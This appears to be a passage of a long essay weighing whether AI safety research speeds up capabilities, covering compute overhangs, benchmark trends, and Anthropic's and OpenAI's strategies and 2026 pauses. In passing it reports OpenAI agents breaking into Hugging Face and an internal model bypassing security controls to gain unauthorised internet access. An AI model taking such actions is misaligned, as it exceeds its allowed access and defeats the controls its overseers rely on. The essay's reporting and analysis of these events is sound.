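*E* = *H* × *M* × *U*.

*E* is the effective strength of the AI systems people use, *H* is the computing power used to train them, *M* is how much the methods get from each unit of that power, and *U* is the share of the models' ability that people use. Suppose, for illustration, that companies could buy twice as much computing power as they use, methods three times as efficient remain undiscovered, and half of the models' ability goes unused. Using up all three overhangs would multiply *E* by 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

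Only hardware depends on factories that take years to build. Finding a good method early slows later progress only if it leaves less for later researchers to find. *U* can't rise above 1, so any one model's unused abilities run out, but each new model brings more.

Safety research mostly raises *M* and *U*. RLHF and better scaffolding raise *U*, and an interpretability finding that led to a better network design would raise *M*. The main exception is the OpenAI safety team's role in scaling up language models, which raised *H*. The chip supply is the clearest reason to expect slower progress later to offset a speedup now, but it therefore has little to do with the direct side effects of most safety research. It matters more for indirect effects, such as when a safety method makes a product popular and the company spends the proceeds on chips.

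### What a delay in spending would store up

The size of an overhang depends on how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year, so a developer can match this year's model next year with less than a third of the training compute. The estimate relies on a theoretical model and on comparisons within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It is consistent with an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues.

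If a capability needs *N* units of training compute today, then after *t* years it needs

*N* / 3.5^*t*.

| Delay | Compute needed for the same capability | Gain from spending the original budget after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53% | 1.9 times |
| 1 year | 29% | 3.5 times |
| 2 years | 8% | 12 times |
| 3 years | 2% | 43 times |

These figures support the worry about overhangs. If companies stopped increasing their spending for two years while researchers kept improving the methods, the first company to spend the original budget would get twelve times as much for it.

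How long such a freeze would delay progress depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose training compute normally grows fourfold a year, an invented figure, and better methods raise the growth in effective compute to 4 × 3.5 = 14 times a year. After a one-year freeze, training compute is a quarter of what it would have been. If developers resume normal growth from that level, every later milestone arrives about six months late, because better methods have made up for the other six. If they immediately use all the compute they held back, they return to the old path, so later milestones are not delayed and progress that would have taken months arrives in one jump.

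Both outcomes assume that methods keep improving while spending stays flat. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* rejects that assumption. In its model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which requires that better methods depend on compute. This dependence is plausible because researchers test new methods by running large experiments. If it holds, a freeze would delay milestones by the full year and leave no stock of new methods to use when more chips arrive, although the unspent money would remain. A stronger dependence therefore weakens the case that early spending prevents an overhang.

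### Did progress slow down?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch, the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT set off the surge of investment. The table gives the growth between record-setting models, calculated from Epoch's published scores.

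| Models | Period | Change in score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best non-reasoning models, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | March 2023 to February 2025 | 126.2 to 137.6 | 5.8 |
| Best reasoning models, o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 136.6 to 150.0 | 14.8 |
| Best reasoning models, GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | August 2025 to June 2026 | 150.0 to 162.5 | 14.9 |

Progress sped up with reasoning models, and the faster rate then held steady for almost two years. It looks as if researchers opened up a software overhang. Epoch's two trend lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, so the new method was worth about nine months of progress at the old rate. On the simplest version of the payback argument, growth should have slowed after the jump, but its rate more than doubled.

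But reinforcement learning on checkable problems was a new place to spend money, and companies may still be using up the easy gains there. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Companies hadn't focused on that setting, and scores improved at a constant rate throughout. WeirdML is the closest thing in the data to a comparison group, and it suggests that progress sped up where companies directed their training, but it is a single benchmark with only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

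Task length is the other widely used measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Epoch found that growth in this measure sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

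METR began to run out of long tasks just as the payback argument most needed testing. In January 2026, it more than doubled its set of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The following month it reported that even the larger set was nearly saturated. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For much of 2026, the chart would not have clearly shown either a slowdown or a further speedup. METR added much longer tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

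The earlier trend in time horizons is fairly solid, and for this question the trend matters more than the length of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

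Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a distortion that does affect the trend. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Small improvements in early models produced large gains in horizon until the models reached 30 minutes. Correcting for this would make later progress look faster relative to early progress, the opposite of what the payback argument predicts.

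### Rising costs and more money

The prediction of rising costs has been more accurate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 at public prices, 62% more than in September. For the heaviest tenth of users, the figure was at least $23,000. A rise of 62% a month can't last long, since it would multiply use more than 300-fold in a year.

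The shortages of memory chips and electrical power in 2026 also fit Christiano's account, but they are weak evidence for it. Shortages occur when demand grows faster than supply, which would also happen if early success kept attracting money. The shortages would support his account only if they slowed progress more than they would have without the early spending.

So far, revenue growth has sped up rather than run into limits. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 he covers. More revenue pays for more computing power, which makes better products and brings in more revenue. This is the momentum that Christiano doubted. Part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share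 of the total, since Anthropic has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If they kept growing 10 and 3.5 times a year, Anthropic's rising share alone would lift combined growth from 4.7 times in 2025 to about 6 times in 2026. The rest of the increase to 8 would have to come from one or both companies growing faster.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord predicted that the limits would cause little slowdown that year but an appreciable one from 2027. He estimated that companies could increase the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and that they could afford roughly another tenfold after that. If this compute grows tenfold a year, companies will complete the first increase within a year, which fits his prediction.

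He also argued that much of the recent gain is expensive to use. Reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to use longer chains of thought well, so each answer takes more computing. Benchmarks that ignore cost therefore overstate the value of these gains to customers who pay for each answer. Ord also thinks benchmarks have become less representative because companies can apply this training only where they can check the results.

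If he is right, reasoning models created an overhang that the industry is now using up, and slower growth should follow. But a slowdown in 2027 would not show that early spending caused it, because progress from any method that depends on exponentially growing inputs will slow when companies can no longer supply them, regardless of when they started.

### Could AI-assisted research remove the limits?

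Other forecasters expect AI systems to do so much of the research that progress speeds up even if chips are scarce. The strongest evidence comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes their main result, which is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration. They saw no significant bottleneck in computing power, data or ideas for the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times during the work.

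The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Epoch's public scores suggest a reason for the lower figure. Anthropic's best scores rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5, or 1.7 times as fast. Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5 at release, while Fable 5 took the lead. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have been catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. METR also saw scores for unreleased models, which might show an acceleration that isn't yet visible at the public frontier.

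Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He also had a commercial reason to withhold it. But if he is right, a software overhang exists at every company that lacks Anthropic's methods, and a safety report could have closed part of it. That would count somewhat against Christiano's view that measuring AI systems openly does little to speed up the people already pushing hardest.

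Staff at Anthropic who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Twelve times the productivity and twice the progress are compatible if AI speeds up only some of the work. If a share *f* of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest goes at the old speed, the overall speedup is

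1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/12).

This equals 2 when *f* is about 55%. Even infinitely fast AI on the same 55% would raise it only to 2.2, so under this simple model, further acceleration depends mainly on AI taking over more kinds of work. OpenAI's figures suggest that this process is uneven. Its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

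Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data undermine forecasts of rapid takeoff. He finds that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But OpenAI reported large gains between March and October, with success rising from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

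Both accounts can be true. Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two pairs of figures gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours and 13 minutes, doubling roughly every five months, but an 80% horizon that rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is crude, because each curve has only two points and the 80% figures lie far outside the measured range. But it suggests that agents are improving quickly at long tasks they sometimes complete, and much more slowly at work that people can leave unchecked. Research that needs constant checking will remain limited by human time for longer.

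Christiano wrote in 2023 that if AI comes to do most of the research, a later day would be worth more because AI systems would do so much work in it, but time lost earlier would also be harder to recover. He thought the two effects cancelled out, leaving the tradeoff between losing time early and gaining it later about the same.

By November 2026 Christiano was far more worried. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. The magazine calls that timescale an outlier even among people who fear AI catastrophe. According to thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. This is consistent with his earlier estimate,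 which put a high value on extra days close to powerful AI. But the slower progress that was supposed to offset the early speedup has not arrived, or not on a scale that reassures him.

### Effort on safety

Another part of his estimate has held up better. He expected work on risk to grow sharply once the danger became concrete, which is one reason a later day might be worth two earlier ones. OpenAI says that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that growth picked up after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. This is one company's count of its own work, and it doesn't measure how much that work reduced risk. The break-in can't explain the whole increase, since some of it came earlier, but the faster growth afterwards fits the idea that visible danger draws more effort.

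### Only one history

The payback fraction compares what happened with what would have happened without the early investment, which nobody can observe. The same published scores are therefore consistent with different fractions. Suppose the investment brought the capabilities of 2024 forward by six months, or seven points at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year. The index reached 162.5 in June 2026. If it would have reached 155.5 without the investment, none of the six months came back and the payback fraction is 0. If it would have reached 159, three of the six months came back and the fraction is 0.5.

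Steady growth doesn't refute Christiano, because growth might have been faster if companies had rushed in later with more money and a larger stock of untried ideas. A slowdown wouldn't confirm his view either. But the record counts against the strong version of the claim, in which early investment uses up so much that progress visibly slows within two or three years.

The record is even less informative about any single safety method. Habryka and Christiano disagreed about whether ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI one week closer or sixteen. On Epoch's trend, those estimates correspond to 0.3 and 4.3 points. Epoch's own 90% range for a record-setting model in June 2026 runs from three points below the trend to five above it, so even a sixteen-week effect would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation between models.

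## The record of safety-focused developers at the frontier

A safety method can also affect which company is ahead. If it makes Claude a better product, Anthropic earns more money and stays closer to the frontier, and Anthropic's supporters think the world is safer with the company there. They are right only if three conditions hold. Anthropic has to be more careful than its rivals even when care is expensive. Its position has to make a difference, either because a less careful company would otherwise lead or because rivals and governments follow its example. And Anthropic has to benefit from the method before its rivals do, since a gain that every company gets at once doesn't change which one is ahead.

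Let *L* be the probability that the careful company is leading when the first very dangerous systems arrive, *r* the risk of catastrophe if it is, and *R* the risk if another company is. A side effect that raises *L* by Δ*L* lowers the risk by

Δ*L*(*R* − *r*).

With the invented values *R* = 10% and *r* = 8%, raising *L* by five percentage points lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If each month of lost preparation adds 0.2 points, as in the example about readable designs, the side effect lowers risk overall only if it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems by less than about two weeks, so a small difference in caution between companies can't justify much acceleration.

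### Why Anthropic wanted to be near the front

Anthropic's reasons were partly scientific. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. If large models are very dangerous, showing it will also require large models. Buying access to another company's model isn't enough, because researchers have to look inside a model and retrain it. Christiano's experience supports the claim that some safety methods need large models, since most of the work that was supposed to follow RLHF went badly until models became much larger.

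This is a good reason to have large models to study, but it doesn't show that a safety-focused company should sell the best one. The usual argument for selling it is that a company needs money from investors and customers to keep paying for larger training runs. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak objected that the statement left out incentives altogether. He thought the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to go faster, and that a claim to resist it needed a long justification. He also found no explanation of why other companies would take notice of Anthropic's safety work.

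Anthropic has since described its strategy as a "calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. But Anthropic's founders had already helped to bring powerful AI closer, so they can't assume it would have arrived without them.

### What the founders did at OpenAI

Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of his colleagues later founded Anthropic with him. In her book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that he wanted the company to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. At the time, researchers considered a model large if it had been trained on a few dozen chips. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once, while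 some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Training a very large model was meant to lengthen OpenAI's lead, which would leave time to make the model safe.

GPT-3 was an early test of the frontier-presence argument, and it didn't go as Amodei planned. OpenAI offered commercial access to the model in June 2020, a decision that wasn't his to make. DeepMind responded by putting more resources into language models. Researchers at Google and Meta asked their leaders to do the same, but the leaders held back until ChatGPT came out.

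A critic on the EA Forum argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders had shortened timelines so much, by scaling up GPT and then starting a competitor, that nothing they did afterwards could make up for it. The critic guessed that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed. The best evidence for this is that everyone else moved slowly. Google invented the transformer but didn't invest heavily until a rival's product alarmed it.

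But that guess is about OpenAI as a whole. Hao reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders also wanted a very large model, so without Amodei's team the company might still have built GPT-3, only somewhat later. Christiano offered a different defence. He thought in hindsight that the early progress had reduced a real hardware overhang. His estimate that this was worth more than all the extra safety work slower progress would have allowed is a guess, like his other estimates of time regained later.

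The episode also raises a problem for Christiano's estimate of the total harm from side effects, which implied that safety research produces 0.1% to 1% of capability progress. A participant in a LessWrong discussion argued that the estimate should also count helping to create AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have made a large share of the past decade's progress, and both have had close ties to safety researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that the two companies produced 30% of that progress and that half of their share would have happened elsewhere anyway. The remaining 15% amounts to a year and a half of progress, compared with four days to five weeks on Christiano's figures.

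An estimate for a typical safety project should leave out the founding of a company, which is not a side effect of a research result. It should be included when the research is the reason the company exists, and Anthropic gives the need for safety research on frontier models as a major reason for its existence. Conjecture noted in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that work advancing capabilities will happen more often than is ideal, because one group can do it without anybody else's agreement and the group most optimistic about its own effect makes the choice for everyone.

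Another participant in the discussion expected this problem to shrink. Years ago, safety researchers were a small part of the AI field but a large part of the people who took AGI seriously, so they started the companies that pursued it. Now that many researchers take AGI seriously, each additional safety researcher should speed up its development less. The first participant disagreed, because many newcomers accept AGI only because it has become respectable, and lack original ideas about how to build it. In this participant's view, Anthropic caught up from far behind partly because its staff thought seriously about AI systems that improve themselves.

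### From holding back to leading

Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It started offering Claude to customers only when publicly available models had nearly caught up. The delay probably hurt the company, because ChatGPT became famous in the meantime. Anthropic also said that it generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up the field.

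Anthropic's plans soon became more ambitious. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained an investor pitch in which the company proposed to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. That July, Anthropic enabled Claude to process about 75,000 words of text at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT could. It released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and in October it was the first to release an agent that could operate a web browser. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 topped Epoch's index.

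Some critics say that Anthropic broke a promise. They say its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, and that it later described Claude 3 Opus as an advance on the frontier without admitting that its policy had changed. The evidence for a promise is mostly second-hand, though the company's behaviour clearly changed. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress and intended to be thoughtful about demonstrations, but it did not commit to staying behind competitors.

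Whether Claude 3 did much harm is less clear. One EA Forum commenter thought that a model slightly better than GPT-4 on selected tests, a year after GPT-4 came out, could hardly speed up the whole field. Another replied that rivals and investors react to the perception of a race. This is the same disagreement as over ChatGPT's benchmark scores and popularity.

### A promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic also planned commitments that outsiders could check, and that September it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to exceed certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. Christiano, who had recently joined a trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, thought such policies made a pause more likely if companies couldn't build safeguards quickly enough. He also warned that voluntary commitments wouldn't replace regulation, since some companies would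 never adopt them. Oliver Habryka disliked the name, which he thought implied that a company can clearly scale up responsibly and should do so by default.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the independent research group AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. In her view, the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm today's chatbots can do.

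The new condition resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the leading team takes more care when its lead is larger. It gives the frontier-presence argument some support, because a side effect that widens Anthropic's lead makes a pause more likely under the company's policy. But a company that is willing to pause only when it is well ahead offers little protection in a close race. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

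### Pauses and delays in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back several times in 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, reports Amodei's claim that withholding the Mythos model probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. In August both companies paused some of their reinforcement learning (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026; OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's larger pause came in September, after an internal model bypassed security controls and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model.

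| Company | Start (2026) | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February | Release of Mythos | About four months |
| Anthropic | August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards |
| Anthropic | November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

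Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but on Epoch's trend of 14 points a year it is worth about 1.6 points, too little to show up in the published scores. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic would need almost nine six-week delays to gain a year, and the world would gain that year only if the other companies waited too.

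The delay also has to be compared with Anthropic's speed, which METR found had roughly doubled in a year. At twice its old speed, a company that stops for six weeks still makes 92 weeks of progress at the old rate in the remaining 46. Anthropic's delay was only partial, because smaller-scale research continued and made up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

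In October, Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing documents that it had chosen to postpone training a new model by more than a month. Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The blogger accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November.

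Other steps are better evidence that Anthropic is giving up some capability progress for safety. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to work on safety and security, and that more than 100 others are following. Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, so the effect of the wait depends on how the company distinguishes safety research from capabilities research.

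Some Anthropic employees doubt that the company is careful enough. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and two current employees publicly agreed with him (Fortune, 2026).

All this makes Anthropic look more careful than a company that has never delayed anything, but the difference from OpenAI in 2026 is smaller. OpenAI's September pause followed a security failure, while Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. Acting before a failure is an advantage, but one example doesn't make *R* − *r* large.

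### How rivals and governments responded

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that caution spreads from one company to others, which he calls a "Race to the Top." For example, when people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes that customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence.

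There is some evidence that safety-minded people do prefer Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, whose risk estimates Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used, left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character. But the recruitment story is Amodei's own account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also suggests, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that candidates might praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's importance. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

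The promise to admit outside evaluators is a better test, because people can compare what each company said with what it did. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge.

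Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic hasn't fully kept its promise either. Both companies have let evaluators in, but neither shows them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. So the practice did spread, as a promise within hours and in a weaker form within about two months. That is modest evidence for Amodei's theory, though the break-in at Hugging Face may also have contributed, since it gave OpenAI its own reasons to invite outside scrutiny.

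The pauses are weaker evidence of influence. OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's September essay, and its September pause was a response to its own incident. The Business Times describes Anthropic's November delay as echoing OpenAI's. Neither company's example seems to have slowed the rest of the field yet. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in the same month, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. But the companies had probably started work on these models before September, so any slowdown would take longer to appear.

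Amodei admits that leadership has a cost, because being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz uses this point to argue that Anthropic doesn't need to be first if it can encourage better safety practices from second place. He adds that its success makes rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards those practices. Whether Anthropic needs to lead depends on how much influence a company loses by falling from first place to second, and nobody has measured that.

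Anthropic's effect on governments is also mixed. Amodei has asked Congress for risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and the power to hold back models whose safeguards are inadequate. Lawmakers probably listen more to the head of a leading company than to an outside researcher. But critics note that Anthropic earlier lobbied against parts of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The Business Times also attributes the better prospects for new laws to public concern and to Democratic victories in the midterm elections, neither of which required Anthropic to be at the frontier.

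### A lead needs secrecy, but influence needs publication

Anthropic has two ways of reducing risk, and they conflict when a safety method also improves capabilities. If the company keeps the method private, it gains an advantage over its rivals, but they can't use the method to make their own systems safer. If it publishes the method, as it should with safety research under Amodei's theory, every company also gets the capability gain.

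Suppose a method saves any company that uses it one month of work, and rivals copy it four months after Anthropic starts using it. Anthropic gains a month on its rivals for those four months. After that, the companies' relative positions are the same as before, and the whole field is a month further along. If rivals would otherwise have needed two years to find the method, they stay further along than they would have been for most of those two years. The temporary lead helps only if dangerous systems arrive, or rivals and governments make important decisions, before rivals copy the method.

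Safety researchers can also spread capability side effects without publishing anything, by changing jobs. Geoffrey Irving, who had built OpenAI's team for learning from human feedback in language models, moved to DeepMind in October 2019. According to Hao, he soon circulated a memo there arguing for scaling up large language models. DeepMind put more resources into them the following year, after GPT-3 came out.

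Anthropic publishes much of its safety research and usually keeps its capability research private, as it did with the details it removed from METR's report. This policy works when a discovery is clearly about safety or clearly about capabilities. RLHF was about both, and Anthropic has defended it as real safety research partly because later methods depended on it. With methods like RLHF, a safety-focused company can't keep a lasting lead and also have the industry adopt its safeguards.

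### OpenAI's case for arriving early

OpenAI gave a different reason for moving fast. In a 2023 essay on the company's plans for AGI, Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, meaning that powerful AI arrives soon but the final approach to it is gradual. He argued that an early arrival would make it easier for companies and governments to coordinate and would leave less spare computing power for a sudden jump, and that a gradual approach would leave time to solve safety problems by experiment.

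Altman's own conduct weakened the argument about spare computing power. When chips became scarce, he asked the United Arab Emirates to invest enormous sums in new chip factories. The EA Forum critic adds that buying chips early encourages manufacturers to make more. Early progress can use up an existing stock of chips, but it can't prevent an overhang if it also causes the industry to build a larger stock.

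Short timelines also seem to have arrived without the slow takeoff that was supposed to come with them. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. Altman's defenders could argue that takeoff would have been even faster with a later start, and the record doesn't rule that out.

Coordination has been partial. Amodei and Altman agreed publicly about pacing, but OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". It now proposes limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with stronger safeguards at each threshold. It suggests basing those thresholds on perplexity,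 a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and has published its own models' progress on that measure. If other companies do the same, that would be better evidence of coordination than more statements of support.

Amodei defends the earlier speed by arguing that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to act independently or to deceive anyone in a serious way. In his view, slowing down to study them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. This is close to Christiano's view that a day near powerful AI is worth more than a day years earlier, and it could excuse some early acceleration.

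But this argument excuses the acceleration only if companies take the extra time once it becomes valuable, so it now supports long delays. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei hasn't explained why he believes AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice if he were wrong.

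### If only careful companies adopt safety findings

Another EA Forum writer argued in 2026 that safety research can make the leading company more reckless, even if every finding is correct. The writer reasoned that without regulation, careful companies add the recommended tests and safeguards, which slows them down, while reckless companies skip them and pull ahead. The leaders then attract more investment and use their better models to improve the next ones, so the gap grows. The writer thought strong safety research with weak regulation would produce a more reckless leader than any other combination of the two.

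The writer called the claim that careful companies are slower perhaps the weakest step in the argument. Anthropic's record is evidence on both sides. A dispute with the US Defense Department led the government to label the company a supply chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products. Yet its revenue has grown faster than OpenAI's. The Mythos and pretraining delays add up to more than five months, which is longer than the gap Amodei describes between the leading companies, and Anthropic is still near the front. Its underlying pace may be faster than its rivals', or the delays may have set it back less than their length suggests. Safety may also attract customers, or Anthropic may not have been careful enough for its caution to slow it much.

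If the argument is right, capability side effects have a benefit that the usual rule against them does not account for. Suppose a set of safeguards slows any company that adopts it by three weeks a year. A careful company with a two-month lead over a rival that skips the safeguards loses that lead in about three years. Now suppose researchers find a version that also saves three weeks of work a year. The careful company no longer loses ground, and the rival can adopt the safeguards without slowing down. Neither company is faster than it was before the safeguards, and only a saving of more than three weeks would bring powerful AI closer.

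RLHF came close to this case on general benchmarks, but it also attracted customers, and companies could spend the revenue on capabilities. A capability side effect helps with uneven adoption only when reckless companies can't copy the saving without the safeguards.

The EA Forum writer preferred regulation and recommended putting more money and people into policy work. A law that binds every company lets researchers recommend expensive safeguards without putting the companies that adopt them at a disadvantage. Amodei and OpenAI now argue along similar lines. Amodei wants Congress to replace Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait with a compulsory one of 60 to 90 days, and OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objected that leading companies with large legal teams would write such rules to shut out newcomers,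 and that Amodei had said nothing about how to keep the regulators in check.

American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept their own pace, a six-month lead would cover four six-week delays, with about two weeks left. Mowshowitz thinks the real margin is wider, because he doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier much further after catching up.

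## Trials of AI systems as safety researchers

A lead of a few months would be worth much more if AI systems could do most of the remaining safety research in that time. Some researchers therefore want to deliberately advance abilities that they expect to help safety research more than capability research. Candidates include judging work that can't be checked against a known answer, reasoning about poorly defined concepts, and strategic competence (making good high-level plans when evidence is scarce). This departs from Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule, as does DeepMind's advice to make safe designs perform better.

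An earlier version of the idea grew out of concern about "slop", AI output that looks like good research but isn't. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* starts from John Wentworth's argument that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe through slop than through scheming, in which a system deliberately deceives its developers. If he is right, safety researchers and capability researchers both need AI systems whose work is sound.

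### Bringing automated safety research forward

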